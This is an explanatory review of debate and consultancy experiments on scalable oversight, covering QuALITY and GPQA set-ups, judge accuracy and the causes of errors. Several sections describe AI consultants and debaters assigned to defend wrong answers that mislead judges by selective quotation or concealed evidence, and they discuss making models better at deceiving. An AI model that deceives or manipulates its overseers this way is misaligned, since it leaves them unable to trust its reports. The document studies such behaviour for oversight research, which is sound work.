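# Debate and consultancy experiments on hard question sets: how far their results depend on debaters knowing more than judges

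## How the experiments work, and what QuALITY and GPQA keep from the judge

Debate and consultancy experiments test whether a judge who cannot answer a question alone can pick the right answer after hearing from others who know more. The judge may be a person or a language model. In debate, the judge chooses between two debaters who argue for opposing answers. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who may be defending the wrong answer. Researchers treat both as small-scale tests of *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor accurately judge the work of a more capable system. The best-known studies appeared between 2023 and 2025 and took their questions mainly from QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts, mostly science-fiction stories) and GPQA (graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry).

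A judge may do better with a debate than without one for several reasons. The debaters may have quoted a text that the judge could not read. They may be stronger models that passed on some of their knowledge. The baseline may be weak. Or the opposing arguments may themselves have exposed the false answer, as the inventors of debate hoped they would. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at how the experiment was set up, especially what the judge does not know and why.

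### The supervision problem and the debate proposal

Developers train today's assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, but nothing in the training makes it truthful.

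*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate against this problem. The paper sorts tasks by what people can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, they cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In the hardest tasks, people cannot assess even a finished answer, because its flaw is too subtle for them to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong too, in which case somebody has to point out the flaw in the criticism, and so on. In a debate, this exchange continues until a person can decide.

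In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to attack the other's false claims. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. If it holds, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

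"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to hear a full comparison of the two places. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree too large to read, and a debate follows a single branch of it. If both agents choose their moves well, the end of that branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about who had the better position.

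Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that takes a question q and some statements and returns yes or no. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) returns yes. Longer debates add more alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge alone can handle only problems solvable in polynomial time.

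Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number x and how many there are up to x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob says which part has the wrong count, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. This takes about twenty halvings for a range of about a million. The judge adds up the counts at each step and, at the end, checks whether that number is prime.

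In this example the judge can see everything the debaters can, and lacks only the means to do the computation. Irving and colleagues also considered questions about material too large to show a person, such as a 10-gigapixel image of the sky. There the agents reveal small pieces of the material as they argue. They note that this works only if the revealed pieces cannot be lies. Debating whether a coin landed heads, for example, is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. In their one experiment, which was of this kind, two agents competed to convince an image classifier about a handwritten digit from MNIST, and the classifier was shown only a handful of pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. So this first experiment limited what the judge could see, although the theory was mainly about judges who cannot compute enough, and much of the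 later literature is split in the same way.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can't yet test oversight on AI systems that surpass everyone, because none exist. Even if they did, testing would be difficult because nobody could mark the results. Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She had in mind the language model GPT-3, which had been trained on a vast amount of writing about illness but tended to answer questions about symptoms like a random internet user. She proposed finding tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. She called this "sandwiching".

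Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the suggestion into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task but lack some of the skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of what they lack, but people can't rely on the model to use it well. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they are confident in the results. The experts then mark the work. Researchers can adjust the oversight method and repeat the cycle. They aim for a method that works the first time, without the experts' corrections, because no experts would be available for a superhuman system.

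Bowman and colleagues ran a more modest trial, in which participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects, and from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. An answer key was used in place of experts. On MMLU, people alone got 57.2% right, the model at its best got 65.6%, and people with the model got 75.4%. On the timed QuALITY questions, the corresponding figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Published estimates were 90% for experts on MMLU and 93.5% for readers with unlimited time on QuALITY.

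Each group in that trial began with five people, but Bowman and colleagues left one person out of each group's results for scoring too well without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). The design requires participants who don't already know the answers, though Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding people who do makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system would.

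The design has spread well beyond exam questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to non-experts who describe software in ordinary language and leave a model to build it. For debate research, though, the most consequential remark may have come from a commenter under Cotra's post, who noted that researchers can easily get non-experts by taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some of the relevant facts. Bowman and colleagues limited the time, while the debate studies on QuALITY withhold facts.

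### One session of debate, one of consultancy

Michael and colleagues ran the version with the most human involvement. People judged every session, and in the main experiments people also did the arguing. Most of those arguing were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A session began with a question about a story and two possible answers, one of them correct. Each debater was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Both had read the story and could consult it throughout. The judge, who had seen only the question and answers, started by writing down how likely each answer seemed.

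The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. In later rounds, the judge could comment or ask questions before debater A replied, followed by debater B. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge saw a round's two speeches only after both were submitted, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have been a clue. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either asked for another round or stopped, which made those probabilities the verdict.

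The scoring rule gave the judge a reason to report their actual confidence. The score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and ends at 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42, while the same confidence in the wrong answer scores about −2.42. The small penalty per round discourages long debates, because with unlimited rounds the debaters would eventually quote the entire hidden story to the judge.

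Debates between language models follow stricter rules. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time in each. Arguments were limited to 150 words each, or 900 for the whole transcript. The debaters also had a scratchpad that the judge never saw. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story's wording exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. This check addresses the same problem as the coin example in the 2018 paper. Without something like it, Khan and colleagues concede, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right, and a judge who had never seen the real story could not find out.

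Consultancy uses one expert, the consultant, instead of two debaters. The consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions. To keep the amount of text the same as in debate, Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits, and Khan and colleagues did the same, allowing 300 words per argument. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant's answer at random. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, and averaged the two accuracies.

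Because of this averaging, a judge can score above 50% in consultancy only by telling good advice from bad. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge nine times out of ten, whichever answer it defends. The judge is then right in 90% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 10% of those with an incorrect one, which averages to 50%. A judge who never believes the consultant also averages 50%. The chance level in debate is 50% too, because there are two answers and one is right.

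Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert advises a non-expert who cannot check the answer, and the expert is dishonest by design in half of all sessions. A real assistant would presumably be right more than half the time, a difference they acknowledge. In *open* consultancy, a later variant, the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. Consultancy also fairly represents ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something structured like a consultancy.

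### Three set-ups and what to compare them with

An appendix to the paper by Khan and colleagues separates three ways of arranging debaters and judges, each with its own baseline, the result that a debate has to beat. Two of the baselines involve ordinary ways to improve a model's answers without debate: showing it a few worked examples or having it reason step by step before it answers.

| Set-up | What differs between debaters and judge | Baseline |
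|---|---|---|
| Information gap | The debaters can read a text that the judge cannot; all may be the same model | Consultancy |
| Capability gap | All see the same material, but the debaters are stronger models | The weaker judge's own accuracy, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |
| No gap | Same model, same material | That model's own accuracy, with the same aids |

The appropriate baseline depends on what the judge lacks. When only the debaters can read the text, a judge working alone is more or less guessing, and almost any contact with someone who has read it should help. Beating that baseline therefore proves little about debate itself. Consultancy is a better comparison because a consultant can also quote the text, so any difference between the two protocols has more to do with having an opponent. When the gap is in capability instead, the judge sees the whole question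 and may well be able to answer it alone. If the judge does as well alone as with a debate, the debate has added nothing, even if it beats consultancy by a wide margin.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made a similar distinction but applied the labels to the questions. *Extractive* questions come with a source text that the debaters can quote and the judge cannot read. *Closed* questions have no source text. They also measured the judge alone in two conditions. *Unaided accuracy* is how often the judge is right when it sees only the question and the answer options. *Full-text accuracy* is how often it is right when it can also read the source, so it exists only for extractive questions. Khan and colleagues call the same two conditions "naive" and "expert".

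With both numbers in hand one can ask how much of the judge's disadvantage a protocol removes. Khan and colleagues use a measure from earlier work on weak models supervising strong ones, the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) ÷ (full-text accuracy − unaided accuracy)

GPT-4-Turbo, a strong OpenAI model of the time, answered 48% of Khan and colleagues' QuALITY questions correctly when judging unaided, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the full text. Debate therefore gained 27.6 of a possible 44.5 points, or about 62%. Khan and colleagues report 60%, on a set of 400 questions. On this measure, 0% means the protocol did not change the judge's accuracy, 100% means it helped as much as reading the story, and a negative value means it made the judge less accurate.

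The measure is useful, but because it is a ratio, a small gain can look large when the gap is small. If a judge scored 80% unaided and the same 92.5% with the text, a debate that added only five points would recover 40% of the gap. The formula can't be applied to closed questions as it stands, because they have no text to read and so no full-text accuracy. Calculating a percentage for them requires another ceiling, such as the debaters' own accuracy, and the result depends on which ceiling is chosen.

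### How QuALITY makes a reader ignorant

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built QuALITY to test whether language models could understand long documents, not for oversight research. Most models at the time could take in only a few hundred words. Their best model answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The articles average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Three quarters of the questions are about fiction from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain books, and most of that fiction is science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are about magazine articles and other non-fiction.

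Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole article and wrote ten questions with four answer options. Two separate groups of annotators then answered the questions. In the first group, five people per question read the question, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the article and five more seconds to answer after it disappeared (the "45 seconds" in most later descriptions). In the second group, another three to five people read the article carefully, with no time limit, and answered all the questions. They also said whether each question had a single best answer and which wrong option was the most tempting, the "best distractor".

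A question stayed in the set if a majority of the careful readers agreed on one answer and a majority found the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 met both conditions. The HARD subset contains the 3,360 of these, almost exactly half, that most of the hurried annotators got wrong. The writers earned bonuses for such questions.

In QuALITY, "hard" means hard to answer in 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues also gave the questions to new annotators who could read at leisure, and the majority vote of these annotators was right on 89.1% of the HARD questions and 93.5% of the whole set. The difficulty lies almost entirely in finding the relevant passages and putting them together. This suits debate experiments because the experimenter can control how hard the questions are by choosing who sees the article.

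The debate studies selected questions more strictly. Michael and colleagues used only HARD questions about the Gutenberg stories that every careful reader had answered correctly. Readers also had to have judged that each question needed more than a sentence or two of context, since otherwise one well-chosen quotation might settle it. Khan and colleagues applied a similar filter and, for the human experiments, also checked by hand that each question still made sense with two options. Both studies kept the correct answer and the best distractor and dropped the other two options.

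The best distractor makes the judge's choice difficult and also gives the debater defending it a plausible case to make. Language models trained to be honest are poor at defending something plainly false, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters on the wrong side often conceded. A story of several thousand words usually contains a few lines that seem to support a tempting wrong answer, and the debater can quote them. On MMLU, by contrast, they found it very hard to get a persuasive case for a wrong answer, and prompting did not fix this.

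Using fiction also keeps judges from relying on general knowledge, which might help with a question about tax law or the Vietnam War but not with one about what a character in an obscure space story feared. The judges' opening estimates in the experiment by Michael and colleagues support this, since they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and each of the two debaters could quote at most 250 characters per round, so a round could reveal no more than about 1.8% of an average story.

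The QuALITY stories are public, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This does no harm when the model is a debater, since debaters are given the text anyway. But a model judge that remembered the stories would have the information the experiment is meant to keep from it. The unaided condition helps check for this. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% there on questions with two options, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which gives no sign that it remembered the stories well enough to answer from them.

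### What GPQA relies on instead

GPQA questions have no accompanying story to hide from the judge. David Rein and colleagues released the collection in November 2023 under the title *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark*. As the title indicates, the questions require advanced training and are hard to answer with a web search. Khan and colleagues say specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them, and report that GPT-4 got fewer than 40% right even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Five of GPQA's eight authors also co-wrote the debate paper by Michael and colleagues, which came out the same month, and two had worked on QuALITY.

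Kenton and colleagues object that the QuALITY judge is "*artificially* limited", and argue that people will differ from superhuman systems in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in what they have been able to read. On a GPQA question, the judge sees what the debaters see, so if it still cannot answer, it lacks the physics or chemistry. This makes GPQA attractive for oversight research, because the judge is closer to the position of a human supervising a system that knows more science than she does. Khan and colleagues specifically suggested trying debate again on GPQA with a weaker judge once better models arrived.

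Experiments on GPQA had to wait for better models because the debaters must know something the judge does not. Hidden stories guarantee this because only the debaters can read them, but on a GPQA question debaters have only what they learned in training. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA with the models they had and reported, as an anecdotal observation, that the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case, so the judge got no help. A useful experiment on GPQA needs debaters who know the science and a judge who does not, and the experimenter can arrange this only by choosing models of suitably different strength.

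Kenton and colleagues tested GPQA both with and without a text that only the debaters could read. In their closed version, debaters and judge receive only the question and two options, the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. In their extractive version, the debaters also receive a text that explains the answer. Both versions test the same science, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but in the extractive version the judge's disadvantage no longer depends on how much of that science the debaters learned in training.

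For the same reason, stronger judges affect the two gaps differently. On QuALITY, a much stronger judge model that has not memorised the story still has to guess until someone quotes the text. On closed GPQA questions, each improvement in the judge's knowledge of science leaves fewer questions on which it needs help, and a judge that can work out the answer can ignore the debaters.

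## Judges who cannot read the story: results on QuALITY

### Two null results, with the story on the screen

The first two debate experiments on QuALITY found that arguments did not help judges, but in both, the judges could look at the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets copied from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. The two sides wrote independently and did not reply to each other.

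The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. The whole story then appeared with the arguments and snippets, and clicking a snippet scrolled to it in the story. When the time ran out, everything disappeared and the judge had 30 more seconds to answer. For comparison, the same workers answered other questions with the story alone, or with the story and snippets but no arguments.

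Judges were more accurate when they saw snippets from the story, but adding arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. In about half the questions, the wrong option had tempted QuALITY's hurried readers and was also the one its careful readers considered the best distractor. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The ordering was the same on the other questions. Lack of reading time probably doesn't explain this, because accuracy in pilots was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them, but their accuracy was no different from that of the other judges.

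Parrish and colleagues suspected that one turn was too short, because neither debater could point out flaws in the other's argument. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Their 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. They made one judgement after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each, and could consult the full story both times.

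Judges who saw only the story and snippets got 74.8% right both times. Those who also saw arguments got 72.8% right, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain why judges did no better with them. In a sample rated by members of the research team, all four kinds of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and most counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The raters also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to dispute, so the wrong answer was about as easy to defend as the right one.

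Later descriptions are imprecise about what these judges could see. Michael and colleagues, for instance, say that judges in both experiments had 90 seconds with the text, but this is true only of the one-turn experiment. An ordinary reader gets through perhaps a quarter of a 5,000-word story in five minutes, and these judges could also jump straight to the passages that the snippets came from. They were already right about three times in four without any arguments. The two null results therefore apply only to judges who can check the source themselves.

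### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues made three changes. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge question both sides, and let each debate run until the judge ended it, so that a debater who made a false claim always had to expect a reply.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. In some sessions, GPT-4 did the arguing instead. The group completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023, under the rules and scoring described earlier.

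| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The main result is the ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy. The gap is barely significant (p = 0.04, or p = 0.0487 after allowing for differences between judges), and a rough 95% interval for it runs from about zero to about 20 points. The two protocols also did not run side by side. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, when participants had months of practice with human debates and none with the alternatives. On its own, the gap is moderate evidence that debate beats consultancy.

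Only the judges of human debates averaged better than −1, the score for stopping at once with 50% on each answer. In the other three conditions, judges were right at least 74% of the time but would have scored higher by stopping at once. They lost points for extra rounds, and the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who ends with 5% on the correct answer scores about −4.3 before any deduction for rounds. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

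Even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%, because some of QuALITY's official answers are wrong or arguable. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct, given the whole story. They rated it a toss-up in about 10% of cases and more wrong than right in another 3%. Counting each toss-up as half a correct answer, Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above the judges' accuracy in human debates. GPT-4-Turbo's full-text accuracy matches this ceiling only by coincidence, since Khan and colleagues measured it directly, on a different selection of questions.

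Judges of human debates also did better than judges of consultancies while seeing less of the story. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the text on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges put little trust in a consultant's unsupported claims, so the consultant has to keep quoting the story, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent has the chance to refute it and doesn't. If they are right, the judges learned from the exchange between the debaters as well as from the quotations.

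### Consultants who lie badly

When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference well within chance. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 was a poor debater. In each round of human debate, the two sides together quoted 362 characters of new material out of a permitted 500. In GPT-4's debates the figure was 127, and 35% of what GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same session. Judges also rated GPT-4 much lower than human debaters for engaging with the other side's arguments.

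GPT-4 was also bad at lying, which made consultancy look better than it would have with a more capable consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. One would expect the reverse, since the facts support the right answer.

The likely explanation is that judges could catch an unskilled liar but could never be quite sure that a consultant was honest. Participants found that when GPT-4 was the consultant and was defending a wrong answer, it often gave away the correct one if they asked it to summarise the whole story or asked about the answer it was arguing against. They also learned to be suspicious when its quotations had little to do with its claims. Catching the consultant in a lie settled the question. When the consultant was honest, there was no lie to find, and the judge was left wondering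 whether it was truthful or just hadn't given itself away yet.

Human consultants reversed the pattern, deceiving the judge in 40% of the sessions where they defended the wrong answer. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if honest and dishonest sessions were evenly split, judges must have been right in roughly 88% of the honest ones. Skill therefore made consultants more convincing when they were honest and much more likely to mislead the judge when they were not. In one example from the group's notes on tactics, a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence on the other side can reply that the story contains none, and the judge has no way to check.

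So the 80% for GPT-4 consultancy partly reflects how poor that model was at deceiving people in 2023. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that its training to be helpful and honest may have caused this weakness, and that better prompts might have made it better at deceiving.

### Better model debaters, and judges of both kinds

Khan and colleagues put much more work into the debaters. At each turn GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second model, which had not read the story, selected the one most likely to persuade. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to stop debaters from conceding when they were arguing for the wrong answer.

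They started with 30 human judges from a commercial annotation platform and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Selecting by accuracy would have required the correct answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. In the final test, these judges gave 953 judgements on 47 questions, without feedback on whether they were right. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, showed their judges the correct answer after every session.

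The results of both studies, with the contribution of the consultant separated from that of the opponent, are as follows.

| Judges and experts | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Consultancy over unaided | Debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 24 points | 10 points |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 18 points | 10 points |
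| GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 6 points | 22 points |

The "about 50%" in the first row is inferred from the judges' opening probabilities, because Michael and colleagues did not test unaided judges separately. Khan and colleagues did, but in a separate experiment on 24 other questions, so their 60% is only roughly comparable with the figures beside it. The 60% also suggests that people who know nothing about the story can sometimes pick up hints of the answer from the wording of the question and its options.

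For human judges, most of the improvement over working alone came from contact with anyone who had read the story, even an adviser assigned to mislead them half the time. Adding an opposing debater raised accuracy by another ten points in both studies. Khan and colleagues had stronger statistical support for this gain than Michael and colleagues: p = 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and p = 0.048 when they asked questions themselves. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different debaters, judges and session rules.

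The 22 points in the last row should be read differently, because the model judge got almost nothing from consultancy. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers behind the New York University study explained that the judge model was far too easy to exploit and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Combined with an average accuracy of 54%, that implies it was right in roughly 94% of sessions with an honest consultant and 14% of sessions with a dishonest one. A judge this credulous gains a great deal from hearing a second debater, however good or bad that debater's arguments are. The human judges' ten points better indicate how much an opponent helps a reasonably careful judge.

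With the stronger GPT-4-Turbo as debater, debate outperformed consultancy, which it had not done with GPT-4. Human judges were right in 78% of debates in the earlier study, which used GPT-4, and 88% in the later one. Accuracy in consultancies barely changed, going from 80% to 78%. The studies used different questions and judges, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Michael and colleagues' view that the main fault of their AI debaters was failing to find and use the evidence.

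Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the full stories. Judges scored 88% with debate, while careful readers scored 89% on QuALITY's HARD questions. However, Khan and colleagues selected their questions more strictly, so they regard 89% as a lower bound for what readers would score on their set, and the gap between debate and reading the story may be wider than one point.

Judges' stated confidence was also more useful in this study. In debate, 65% of judgements were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. People judging debates tended to be underconfident, while model judges were overconfident, particularly in consultancy, where they could be almost certain of a wrong answer. Combining several people's judgements in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

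### What an opponent brings out

Michael and colleagues printed a pair of sessions in full that shows how the gain can arise. They chose the pair to illustrate the contrast, so it isn't evidence of how common the pattern is. In the story, "The Cool War", a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. The distractor is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

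The debater arguing for the wrong answer had a strong quotation from Pashkov, who tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on this answer. The opponent kept returning to later scenes. In one, the Cubans complain after their arrest that a Russian has framed them. In another, Pashkov has lifted an invoice from the Cubans and drops it in a stolen car, where the authorities find it. The judge ended at 99% on the correct answer, noting that these events came after the arms sale and that the other debater had not contested them.

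In the human consultancy on the same question, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer and used the same line about disturbances near the United States. The judge did not reach the right answer. A consultant defending the wrong answer has no reason to mention the invoice, and a judge who doesn't know about the invoice can't ask about it.

Both research teams read the sessions that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, allowing more than one per session. In consultancy, the most common cause by far was that the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 52% of errors in the study by Michael and colleagues and 74% in the study by Khan and colleagues. Often the consultant had picked quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. As Khan and colleagues point out, a judge who sees no contrary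 evidence cannot tell whether the consultant is honest and there is none, or the consultant is hiding it.

Debates mostly failed for a related reason, which was that the honest debater did not use the right evidence. Michael and colleagues found this in 46% of mistaken debates, and Khan and colleagues found poor choices of quotation in 67%. In both protocols, then, judges typically err because a decisive passage reaches them in a weak form or not at all, but this happens more often in consultancy. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, so this kind of failure affected about 16% of all consultancies and 8% of all debates. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues gives about 14% and 7%. The failure labels for the two protocols don't match exactly, and the earlier study had only about 25 mistaken sessions of each type, but on these figures this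 kind of failure accounts for most of the ten-point gap in error rates.

The other debate errors had more to do with the judges. In a third of the mistaken debates in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could answer the argument that had swayed them. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In the later study, Khan and colleagues judged that the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of mistaken debates, for instance because it depended on the story as a whole.

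### Rounds, questions and quotations

If debates help mainly by getting evidence out of the story, long exchanges may not be necessary. Khan and colleagues found signs of this when they gave model judges debates of one to six rounds. More rounds did not improve accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same as debates grew longer, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became much less accurate after the second round. In the first round, neither debater sees the other's argument, so a judge can benefit from a debate before it includes any rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up from the New York University group with debaters trained for the task, also reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two.

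Consultancy did improve with more rounds, as the model judge became less inclined to believe the consultant, particularly a dishonest one. A judge facing a lone consultant has to develop the scepticism that an opponent in a debate supplies from the start.

Letting the judge ask questions did not help in debate either. Human judges were just as accurate when they read a finished transcript as when they questioned the debaters during the debate, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions on their behalf. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Competing debaters may already cover the points a judge would ask about. The judges might still object to shorter debates, since in a survey of 16 of them, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% wanted more than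 three rounds.

These findings help explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit and the later studies did. Michael and colleagues made three changes. They lengthened the debates, let the judge ask questions, and hid the story from the judge. The first two did not raise accuracy when Khan and colleagues tested them, so the hidden story is the most likely cause. The evidence is indirect, because the tests of length used model judges while Parrish and colleagues used people, and because the later studies also filtered out more of the ambiguous questions. Still, snippets improved accuracy even for judges who had the story, and a judge without it needs them far more.

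The most direct evidence about what judges use comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4-Turbo models in three forms: with arguments only, with verified quotations only, and with both. In both protocols, the judge model did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, clearly better than with both. In this setting, adding arguments to the quotations on balance helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. An expert defending the wrong answer can explain away an awkward passage or misrepresent a harmless one, but has less room to mislead when it can only quote the text.

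People seem to have judged similarly, since 81% of the human judges said in the same survey that they relied mostly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments because transcripts with arguments are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

The ablation suggests that the judge's decision depends on the quality of the evidence, which fits poorly with a common description of the design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses informed debaters and a judge who sees only the transcript, says that the judge must therefore decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments". The opponent still matters, because someone has to want the judge to see the relevant passages, but the opponent can select those passages without arguing better than the other debater.

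The human debates give some evidence that argument helps judges beyond the quotations. Their judges saw less quoted text than the judges of consultancies and were right more often, and the judge of the debate on "The Cool War" gave weight to one side's failure to challenge the other's evidence. The ablation used only model judges, which are easily swayed by fluent prose. Nobody has run it with skilled human debaters and human judges, so it is uncertain how much argument between people adds to the quotations on these stories, though it probably adds something.

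All of these gains depend on the judge being able to trust the quotations. The poor results with arguments alone are an early sign of the danger Khan and colleagues warned of, that a debater could invent a rival story. They also found that model judges sometimes gave weight to quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions to ignore them. Verification shows only that the words appear in the story. A debater can still leave out the sentence that changes their meaning, and the judge needs an opponent to supply it.

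Short stories suit this kind of checking unusually well, because quoting a line settles most disputes about them. Michael and colleagues contrast their sessions with earlier debates that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran on counterintuitive physics questions. In those debates, a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many steps, and neither side could say with confidence which step was wrong, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Michael and colleagues saw little of this on QuALITY.

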